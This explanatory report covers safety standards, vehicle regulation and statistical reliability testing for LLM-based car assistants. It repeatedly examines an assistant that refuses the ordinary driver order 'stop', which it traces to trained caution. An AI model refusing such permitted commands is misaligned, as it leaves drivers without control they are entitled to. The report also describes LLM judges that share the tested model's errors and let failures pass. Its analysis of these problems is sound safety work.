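ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) gives principles from which each project builds its own *assurance argument*, a reasoned case with supporting evidence. Its introduction says the committee did not think it possible to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI in vehicles vary so much and change so fast. The document also does not use the technology classes of TR 5469. A carmaker therefore faces no class III barrier, but it also cannot cite a recognised class and must persuade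 an assessor with its own argument.

The work begins with *safety requirements* derived from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, which the document leaves to other standards. Engineers refine these requirements for the AI element by defining the range of inputs, limiting how often wrong outputs may occur, and choosing measurements and thresholds. The detailed guidance on this step concerns supervised machine learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example. An LLM learns mostly from text that nobody has labelled for driving, so the carmaker must decide for itself what counts as a right answer to each command.

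The dataset has its own life cycle, which runs from safety analysis through design, verification and validation to maintenance. A carmaker can follow these steps for the voice commands it collects, but not for the web text on which the upstream developer trained the model. For the commands, it can check, for example, that they include regional accents, road noise and shouting children.

The next stage, in which engineers choose the AI technology and the architecture around it, therefore matters more. If they know little about the training data, they have more reason to limit what the model can do and to check its output independently.

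*Verification and validation* start with tests of the AI component, continue with virtual and physical tests of the whole AI system, and end with safety validation. Engineers use a separate safety analysis to look for the causes of inadequate outputs, and an annex gives a worked example using STPA. The results go into the *assurance argument*, where engineers must weigh numerical targets against qualitative reasoning and judge whether the argument as a whole is convincing.

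In the last stage, *operation*, the carmaker collects data from cars on the road, periodically re-examines the argument, and plans for retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment. For the assistant, that could mean recording every refusal, and every command the driver repeated or cancelled.

The document covers the principles of established kinds of machine learning, but according to ISO it does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, which include all LLMs. Engineers will therefore have to work out largely for themselves how to treat sampling, hidden prompts and trained refusals.

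The other gap concerns models outside the car. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how the vehicle interacts with an external AI element but not how that element is developed. If the assistant sends the driver's words to a model in a data centre, the carmaker must still deal with the effects of a bad reply, but the model's training is out of scope. ISO suggests using the document as a reference for such elements where no guidance exists for their own field. A carmaker could make this a contract requirement if the model's developer agreed.

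### Value alignment and the order to stop

ISO/PAS 8800 does include one idea from research on general-purpose AI, *value alignment*, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and with "the expected human intent of the system". Feakins and colleagues note that the document gives it only a few short sections, and they match the document's five suggested measures to the methods available for LLMs. The last column of the table below applies each measure to the refused order.

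| Measure in ISO/PAS 8800 | Equivalent for an LLM | Effect on the refused "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Tests for harmful behaviour, by the developer or in the vehicle | Finds the refusal only if testers try ordinary orders as well as harmful ones |
| Ethical framework | A structured argument about which behaviour is acceptable | Can establish that stopping takes priority, but does not make the model stop |
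| Value specification | Instructions in the hidden prompt | May reduce refusals, if the model follows the instruction |
| Reward modelling | Further training on human or AI feedback | May remove the refusal, at high cost and usually only with the developer's help |
| Robustness testing | Repeated tests of one well-defined task | Likely to find the refusal, but only for phrasings that somebody tries |

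Value specification, which means telling a model in plain words how to behave, is the easiest measure to apply but the hardest to rely on. Feakins and colleagues report that prompts have had some early success in other fields but remain untested in safety-critical contexts. They also cite Bloomfield and Rushby, who compare the approach to setting a fox to guard the henhouse. Further training can have unintended consequences, even when the data seem harmless, as in work from 2023 cited by the York paper. A carmaker that trained away the refusal would therefore have to repeat its other safety tests.

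The failure on the single command can be described without the language of values, because an ordinary requirement that "stop" should make the car stop covers it. Such a requirement addresses the cause less well. The refusal came from general training in caution that may affect many other commands, and engineers who correct one phrase leave that training in place.

The definition gives little help when values and intent conflict. A driver who says "speed up" outside a school has a clear intent, and most people would want the car to ignore it. A model that declines risky requests may count as well aligned in a chatbot but badly aligned in a moving car. Before testing for alignment, the carmaker therefore has to write down whose intent the assistant follows in which situations. Feakins and colleagues also want the context of value alignment clearly defined, and they place controls at model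 selection, evaluation and the addition of guardrails. They note that it is unclear whether a hallucination is an alignment failure, a technical limitation or both. These five measures may therefore not be the right ones for hallucinations.

### Automated driving, and the next edition of ISO 26262

ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating complete automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when asked. At Level 4, nobody needs to take over while the car is within its operational design domain. One of the document's annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems.

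UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and common oversights, and developers must address each mandatory item or explain why it does not apply. It covers machines that operate without a supervising human, so it would suit XPENG's robotaxi better than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver. Its lists would still be a useful checklist for the assistant.

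A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. In a July 2026 timetable, the consultancy Omnex expects a second draft in the last quarter of 2026, a draft for international ballot at the end of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* lists the validation of machine learning, sudden handovers to the driver and rare situations among the gaps the committees still have to address.

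ISO confirms the revision in its catalogue, which lists Part 7 as a working draft whose comment period has closed but gives no publication date. Omnex's schedule allows about three months between the ballot draft and the final draft. An ISO ballot at that stage normally takes 12 weeks, which leaves little time to address comments, so the schedule could easily slip. The draft scope also exempts systems already under development when the new edition is published. A carmaker that starts work on an assistant in 2027 could therefore finish it under the 2018 edition.

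### The United Nations rules

Legal requirements apply when a manufacturer wants to sell a car. The main regimes differ in which vehicles they cover and who examines the evidence.

| Rule | Vehicles covered | Who examines the evidence before sale | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Level 3 and above | An approval authority | Draft; adoption due at the end of January 2027 |
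| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Level 3 and above | Each country decides | Agreed in June 2026; not binding by itself |
| China, GB 44721-2026 | Levels 3 and 4, except automated parking | Chinese authorities | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |
| China, GB 47955-2026 | Level 2 | Chinese authorities | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal safety standards | All road vehicles | The manufacturer itself | In force, with no rule specific to automated driving |
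| EU AI Act | Type-approved vehicles, indirectly | Authorities under EU vehicle law | Works through future vehicle rules |

The two UN texts have the same technical content but different legal effects. Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement is a template that members such as the United States, China and Canada may turn into national law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted in June, and all those that voted were in favour.

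The regulation is not yet law, though news reports of the vote could give the impression that it is. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July rules this out, because it calls the text a draft and gives the parties six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which means at least 13. That seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

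A manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the evidence consists of a safety management system, which authorities audit, and a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report significant safety events. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

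This approach helps a manufacturer that uses an LLM, because no fixed test excludes the technology. It makes the authority's job harder, because the authority must judge an argument about a model that even the manufacturer may be unable to inspect. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, also lists requirements in the text that have no matching provision for assessing them.

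In another proposal from the same round of talks, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group argued that the present wording could be read as requiring the system to begin handing over control whenever the user asks. They want a system that relies on a person as its fallback to begin the handover only if it judges that person available to drive. A Level 3 assistant would then be right to refuse when a sleepy user says "let me drive". It should almost never refuse "stop", however, so a general instruction to obey the driver would not be enough.

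None of this covers the car assistant in its usual form, because the driver is still supervising. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems, applies at Level 2.

### China's mandatory standards

China has written one mandatory standard for Level 2 and another for Levels 3 and 4. The Level 2 standard, GB 47955-2026, covers systems that assist in a single lane, in several lanes or along a navigation route. It sets requirements for their functions, data recording, safety assurance and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard will apply to XPENG's smaller model if, as the company's chairman says, that model is a Level 2 system.

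GB 44721-2026 turns a recommended standard from 2024 into a legal minimum for Level 3 and 4 automated driving, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must maintain safety assurance throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. The version published in March 2026 also provided for an assessment of the safety case, according to IGARR's *China* (2026).

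GlobalAutoRegs reports that if a Level 3 user fails to take over, the standard requires the car to be capable of changing lane, try to reach the roadside without blocking traffic, and switch on its hazard lights. The car may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Designers of a car assistant could apply the same rule when a driver says "stop" on a motorway, since the driver rarely wants to halt in the middle lane.

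中国汽车报's *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (2026) explains that annexes to both standards, and to a third on automatic emergency braking, make a review of functional safety documents a condition of market access, alongside track and road tests. Previously, only recommended standards and industry habit covered such documents. The annexes refer to GB/T 34590, China's counterpart to ISO 26262, and engineers pass the Chinese standard's requirements down from the vehicle to its systems and chips. Xi Wenxia, a chip safety specialist interviewed for the article, says the review is needed because road tests cannot reproduce most faults inside a chip, so passing them does not prove that a car stays safe when a chip fails.

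The same reasoning supports reviewing documents about an LLM, because a road test is also likely to miss its rare errors. But a file prepared under GB/T 34590 mainly covers malfunctions. It could show in detail that the processor runs the model correctly and contain almost nothing about whether the model correctly interprets "stop here please". An assessor would have to look for that in the safety case and the evidence on the intended function.

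### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards, and no authority has to approve a car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and its performance. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 of the standards apply to new vehicle designs, including automated ones.

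Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. The UN template could supply one. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) asked for comments on the draft in January. It said that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating such a regulation or tell the UN forum why it has decided it cannot. Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It has proposed chapters on safety cases, safety management and testing, and will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027.

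A carmaker could therefore sell a voice assistant that selects manoeuvres, and would not have to show anyone its safety evidence first. It would still face a recall if the assistant proved dangerous, and lawsuits from anyone injured. These risks give a careful company good reason to gather the evidence anyway, but a careless one may discover a fault only after customers are using the assistant.

### How the EU AI Act treats vehicles

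European cars need type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) introduced EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add the UN regulation shortly after the UN forum's vote in June.

Feakins and colleagues ask whether carmakers will also have to meet the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems without access to the inside of the model. Those obligations mostly do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because the Act places the vehicle approval laws in a group of product laws that it treats separately. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under the vehicle laws. The 2026 compromise on machinery moves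 toward the same approach. The Act's separate entry for road traffic, under critical infrastructure, covers traffic management, such as signal control, and not the software in a car.

The indirect route saves manufacturers from undergoing two overlapping assessments, but the Act's requirements on data quality, logging and human oversight apply to cars only when the Commission writes them into vehicle law. The company that trained the model has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, whether or not its customer makes cars.

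### Whether any of the rules name language models

The AI Act comes closest to addressing LLMs, because its category of general-purpose AI models plainly includes them, but those provisions are not about driving. Published accounts of the Chinese standards describe functions, tests and documents, and do not single out LLMs. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, describes the UN rules as technology-neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

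Neutral wording is practical because a rule that named today's models could be out of date before it took effect, but it gives the people who apply it little guidance. The proposal for a UN working group on AI, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, cited this lack of guidance as its reason, stating that manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions and that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how the companies had developed the AI.

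The UN's experts have begun to address this gap. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan was concerned that people cannot see how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. All three concerns apply to a VLA model. Japan wants to identify the issues before discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, which suggests that the present text has no requirements specific to them.

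The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI instead, covering data, development, testing, changes and monitoring. This would save a great deal of work by avoiding AI-specific product tests and renewed approval each time a manufacturer updates a model. But the proposal is in tension with another paper in the same collection, which does list transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, and generative AI among the techniques used in vehicles. According to that paper, retraining creates a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and have assessed again. The second position is safer for an LLM because retraining can change a wide range of its answers.

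Binding answers will not come soon. The request to start the next phase of work, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, includes a schedule for draft amendments to the UN rules by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

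## Testing and proof of the model itself

A company that puts a language model in a car or an industrial plant needs to know how often the model fails, whatever the rules eventually require. It can run the model many times and count the failures, or try to prove that certain failures cannot happen. Testing can support modest claims about an LLM component at a reasonable cost. Supporting the claims required at higher integrity levels would take centuries of testing, and proofs so far cover only narrow properties.

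### From a requirement to a supervised trial

A test programme starts with requirements that a tester can check. For example, a tester can check "The assistant shall never select a change into an occupied lane" against a log of the manoeuvres and the positions of nearby cars. "The assistant shall respond safely" is too vague, because two testers could watch the same drive and disagree. For the plant adviser, a checkable requirement might be that it never proposes warmer cooling water while the reactor's temperature is rising.

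The testers then choose scenarios to suit what they want to learn. Difficult scenarios, such as contradictory orders or a stuck sensor, reveal faults quickly but do not show how often the system would fail in ordinary use. To estimate that, testers must sample at random from the *operational profile*, which describes what drivers say, in which situations, and how often. Commands invented by an engineer reflect the engineer's own habits instead. Bloomfield and Rushby call sampling from the profile very demanding, and warn that using a system "randomly" does not achieve it.

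Most tests take place in simulation. In an *open-loop* test, the model receives recorded scenes and testers compare its outputs with what a human driver did. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulator carries out each output and computes the next scene, so an early mistake affects later scenes. Only closed-loop tests can show a car drifting slowly out of its lane, or an adviser that keeps a reactor from settling by alternating between two set-points.

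The next step is *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, in which the model runs on the computer that the car or plant will use, with the real network connections, while a simulator stands in for the road or the reactor. Testers can measure the longest delay as well as the average. They can also overload the processor, unplug a cable or freeze a sensor reading, and see how the component responds.

Supervised field trials come last. At first the model receives live data, but its outputs go only to a log. Later the outputs take effect, with a trained driver or operator ready to step in. The trial has to cover the conditions of intended use because, as the National Academies point out, a safety case depends on the system operating in environments similar to those its designers considered.

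If the safety driver brakes, nobody sees whether the car would have hit anything. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Engineers have to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened, including how other road users might have reacted, so their conclusion depends on how accurate the reconstruction is.

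### Judging answers when several are acceptable

Some commands, such as "The front vehicle is weird" in the York trial, have several good responses. A test that accepts only one of them counts the others as failures.

Testers can avoid this by writing down what must not happen in each scene and accepting any other response that serves the driver's purpose. A simulator can check for the prohibited outcomes using distances and speeds. Human judges are usually needed to decide whether a response served the driver's purpose, preferably several who do not know which model produced it. The test report should show any disagreement among them, because a majority vote would hide how unclear the requirement is.

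Some tests can reveal faults even when nobody knows the ideal response, by checking how the model's output changes when testers change its input. If testers mirror a driving scene from left to right, the chosen manoeuvre should switch sides too, apart from differences due to traffic rules. If they raise the reactor's temperature and change nothing else, the adviser should not propose less cooling.

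Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use another LLM to grade the answers. For example, Alpamayo-R1 reports a 45% improvement in reasoning quality, as scored by a large reasoning model. LLM judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own, and swapping the order of two answers can change which one they choose.

Even a fairly accurate judge miscounts failures when they are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are dangerous. The judge catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless responses, which is about 100. It therefore reports about 109 failures, nearly 11 times the true number. People can review the flagged responses and clear the false alarms, but they won't see the dangerous response that the judge missed.

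Errors that the judge shares with the model under test do more damage. If both mistake the wrong side of a line of cones for the lane, the judge will pass every failure of that kind, and a larger test will only produce more wrong passes. People can find these errors by checking a random sample of the responses the judge accepted, as well as those it flagged.

The log should also record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that made four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. They show that an assessor who knows only the total number of errors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even after making pessimistic assumptions about the missing detail.

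### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a component fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, so the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want this chance to be at most 5%, so that a component as bad as p would probably have been caught:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

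The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The number of tests is therefore roughly 3/p, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands | 29 demands | About the size of the York trial |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 demands | A few days of spoken tests |
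| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 demands | A large test with people judging the results |
| Fewer than 0.5 dangerous set-points a year | About 315,000 proposals | Six years of the plant adviser's operation |
| Fewer than 1 in a million hours, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 for continuous functions | About 3 million hours | 342 years on one machine |
| Fewer than 1 in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours | 342,000 years on one machine |

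The same formula gives the highest failure rate consistent with a series of trials without a failure. For 30 trials, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Even a perfect score on the York researchers' 30 commands would therefore have ruled out only failure rates above about one in ten.

These numbers assume no failures. With one failure, the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,740 demands instead of 3,000, and with two it needs about 6,300. Testers have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. If they keep testing until the results support the claim, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

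A component that meets the target can also fail such a test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is a third of the target, it has a 37% chance of completing the 3/p demands without a failure. At a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to be reasonably sure of passing therefore needs a component with a failure rate far below the target.

### Why repeats add so little

An LLM can give different answers to the same input, so testers have good reason to run each scenario several times. But they must not count every run as independent evidence. If a vehicle's assistant interprets "pull up by the blue door" correctly on the first run, it will probably do so on the next 99, and those runs provide little evidence of how it handles other phrases.

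Statisticians describe the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. At r = 0 repeated runs are as informative as runs of separate scenarios, and at r = 1 every repeat gives the same result as the first. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs.

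Suppose a company can do 10,000 runs and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5. With 100 scenarios run 100 times each, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 10,000 runs give about as much information as 198 independent runs.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Failure rate excluded if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 | 198 | Above about 1.5% |
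| 1,000 | 10 | 5.5 | 1,818 | Above about 0.16% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 6,667 | Above about 0.045% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | Above about 0.03% |

The last column is a rough guide, because the design effect strictly describes the uncertainty of an average. More repeats would hardly help in the first row. With 100 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, even a million runs of each scenario would be equivalent to at most 200 independent runs. Repeats are still useful for measuring how unreliable the assistant is on a particular command.

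Correlation between test results can also affect a whole test campaign. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models a system in which each failure makes another failure more likely. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. The chance of seeing no failures is then 1 − p, where p is the probability of failure on a single test, however many tests are run.

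This could happen with an LLM if one hidden prompt in ten made the assistant refuse ordinary orders. A company that used a single prompt in all its tests would have a 90% chance of seeing no such refusals, whether it ran 30 tests or 30 million. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They recommend that assessors state how much they doubt the assumption and include that doubt in the calculation.

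*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence in a system's reliability can grow after a few failures in cases where it would not grow after a perfect record. A perfect record may come from a reliable system or from tests that all repeat one another, whereas scattered failures are evidence that the tests differed.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

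Researchers have known for decades that testing takes too long to demonstrate the reliability required of the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

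Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could instead remove faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. They fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs. For one program, the trend implied that reaching the target would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that remain late in testing take so long to find because they rarely cause failures.

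Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from another direction. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. In their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure, and a poor chance of running for a million. They add that software lacks the continuity that engineers in other fields can rely on. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 30, but a program that handles two inputs correctly may fail on one between them. Similarly, an LLM may handle two wordings of a request correctly and fail on another close to both.

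*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 mph. If the cars do have fatal crashes, measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet some 400 years.

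Critics largely accept this arithmetic but challenge its premises: that the testers start out knowing nothing, that tests run in real time, and that the fleet is small.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Developers always take precautions that give them some confidence in a car before its first drive, according to a researcher who had worked on the question and wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025. Road testing then has to add to that confidence, which takes fewer miles than if they started with none.

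*Conservative Bayesian inference* turns this idea into a calculation. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior belief and updates it with test results. Nobody can justify a full prior, which would specify how likely each possible failure rate is. The conservative method requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

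Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the system meets an ambitious engineering goal. If it misses the goal, the method assumes that its failure rate is just above the claimed limit p, where tests have the most trouble exposing it. After n clean tests, the confidence in the claim is approximately

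θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

If the goal is a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers and the claim is that it is as safe as them, the number of miles required depends heavily on θ. An assessor who starts 90% confident needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

Under the same formula, a company that could justify 90% initial confidence would need about 750 clean tests instead of 3,000 to claim that its car assistant gives fewer than one dangerous response in 1,000 commands. With 10% initial confidence, it would need about 5,200, so the method helps only a company that already has good evidence.

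Evidence to justify initial confidence in an LLM is hard to find. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify conventionally. This supports a claim about the whole car, including its protections, but not a claim about the model. A developer's success with earlier models is weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n similar projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful models, the probability for the sixth would be 6/7, but only if it were similar to the others.

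Failures also increase the mileage this method requires. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% initial confidence. Changing the system adds miles too. If the assessor is 99% sure that a new version is no worse than one with 69 million clean miles, the new version needs another 19 million. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

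Bloomfield and Rushby describe *bootstrapping*, which spreads the burden over time. With 95% initial confidence that the system has no faults, they estimate that a period of operation without failure justifies expecting failure-free operation for about ten times as long. A company could test for 10,000 hours, deploy a few machines for a first year totalling 100,000 hours, and use that experience to justify a larger fleet. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that the earliest users bear the greatest risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider the approach ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. Applying it to an LLM would again require a justification for the initial 95% confidence.

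### Making rare dangers common in simulation

A simulator can run faster than real time, and many copies can run at once. This helps the plant adviser most, because normal operation would take six years to produce the 315,000 proposals in the earlier table. If a simulator needs ten seconds for each one, 100 computers could produce them in about nine hours, provided each proposal responded to a different plant state.

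Butler and Finelli recognised this possibility and calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing to reach their target, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. They doubted that many systems with infrequent inputs could be tested this quickly, because such systems usually take longer to compute each answer, and somebody has to decide whether every answer is right.

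*Importance sampling* saves more time by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting the estimated failure rate. Suppose one drive in 10,000 includes an order to change lane just as another car enters the gap. Testers could include this situation in one simulated drive in ten, 1,000 times its real frequency, and count each resulting failure as a thousandth of a failure. If 1,000 simulated drives contain the situation 100 times and the assistant fails twice, the estimated rate of this failure is 2/1,000 × 1/1,000, or two in a million drives. With ordinary random testing, it would take about half a million drives to produce one such failure.

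The correction is right only if the testers know how often the situation occurs in reality. Traffic records can show how often cars cut in, but nobody knows how often drivers use each phrase they might say at that moment. Testers also cannot make a danger more frequent in the tests if nobody has thought of it. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically need well-validated simulation models or very detailed data, and cite other researchers who want firmer statistical rules for when to stop scenario testing.

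### What large fleets can show

Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet of 100 cars. A decade later, the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, September 2026). Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over that distance.

An independent study supports the general finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, counting crashes that people would normally report to the police. The cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Human drivers would have had about 200. By Kalra and Paddock's precision formula,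 the uncertainty in the cars' crash rate is about 25%, far too little to explain the difference.

With large fleets, the impossibility argument therefore no longer holds for ordinary crashes, but deaths are much rarer. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers, and its record could not show that it was ten times safer. The calculation also assumes that one unchanged system drove all the miles, although developers usually update their cars during testing.

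The average also combines cities with different results. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor argued that overall statistics can be good even when risks are concentrated, for example when cars drive negligently in particular situations or when risk shifts from one group of people to another.

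These figures describe one company's complete vehicle, with its sensors, maps and safeguards, so another carmaker could not use them to support its own language model. They do show the scale of operation a carmaker would need to make a similar claim, but a fleet of that size can exist only after somebody has decided that the first cars are safe enough.

### Whether a systematic fault has a probability

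The draft third edition of IEC 61508 holds that engineers generally cannot assign a probability to systematic failures. If that is right, much of this arithmetic has no probability to estimate, because a model either has a fault or does not.

Butler and Finelli agree that a program considered alone is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. If the assistant always misunderstands one dialect phrase, and drivers use that phrase once in 10,000 commands, a passenger faces a failure rate of one in 10,000 commands, even though the fault is perfectly repeatable.

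This dispute tends to mix two meanings of probability that philosophers and statisticians separate. *Aleatory* probability describes chance in the world, such as how often drivers use the phrase. *Epistemic* probability describes how strongly the evidence supports a belief. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that an assessor usually cannot know the aleatory probability and has to work with the epistemic one. A claim that the assistant "probably" fails less than once in 1,000 commands combines a failure rate with a degree of confidence in that rate.

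Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability figures help a company show that it has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. He argues that engineers can obtain these figures in at least one meaningful case but doubts that they can in every case, so a general requirement in standards is unlikely.

The case for using failure rates is stronger for an LLM than for conventional software. Engineers who reject failure rates for conventional software can instead rely on evidence of how carefully it was specified and reviewed, but an LLM's weights offer little evidence of that kind. Random sampling also introduces chance into an LLM's behaviour. However, a failure rate applies only to a particular use of the model. If a phrase that the model misunderstands becomes more common, the rate rises even though the model has not changed,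 and an attacker who discovers the phrase can cause the failure at will.

### Results from closed-loop tests

Published tests of language-based controllers use far smaller samples than these. They are more useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses than for showing that a model's failure rate is acceptably low.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, 2025 | Bench2Drive: 220 short simulated drives, each with a difficult event | Completed about 67% without a traffic violation |
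| Alpamayo-R1, 2025 | Simulated drives, compared with a version that outputs only a trajectory | At least a quarter fewer close encounters |
| Four general-purpose models, 2026 | DrivingBench: 11 attempts to steer a real car round 127 metres of cones | One model finished the course |
| OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning, 2025 | LIBERO: 2,000 simulated trials of 40 robot-arm tasks | Completed 97.1% |

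The margin of error for SimLingo's result depends on how independent its 220 drives were. If they were fully independent, the margin would be about 6 percentage points. But Bench2Drive has five drives for each of 44 kinds of event. If results within a kind had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3, so the 220 drives would be equivalent to about 73 independent ones and the margin would be about 11 points. Either way, a research model that fails a third of difficult drives is far from the failure rates that functional safety requires.

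Alpamayo-R1's improvement, a quarter fewer close encounters, is relative. It could mean a fall from four in a million drives to three, or from 40% of drives to 30%, and only the absolute figure matters to a safety case. The DrivingBench trial used a real car, but its 11 attempts support only very broad conclusions. The models misread the lane in eight of them, which would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 39% to 94% even if all the attempts had been independent.

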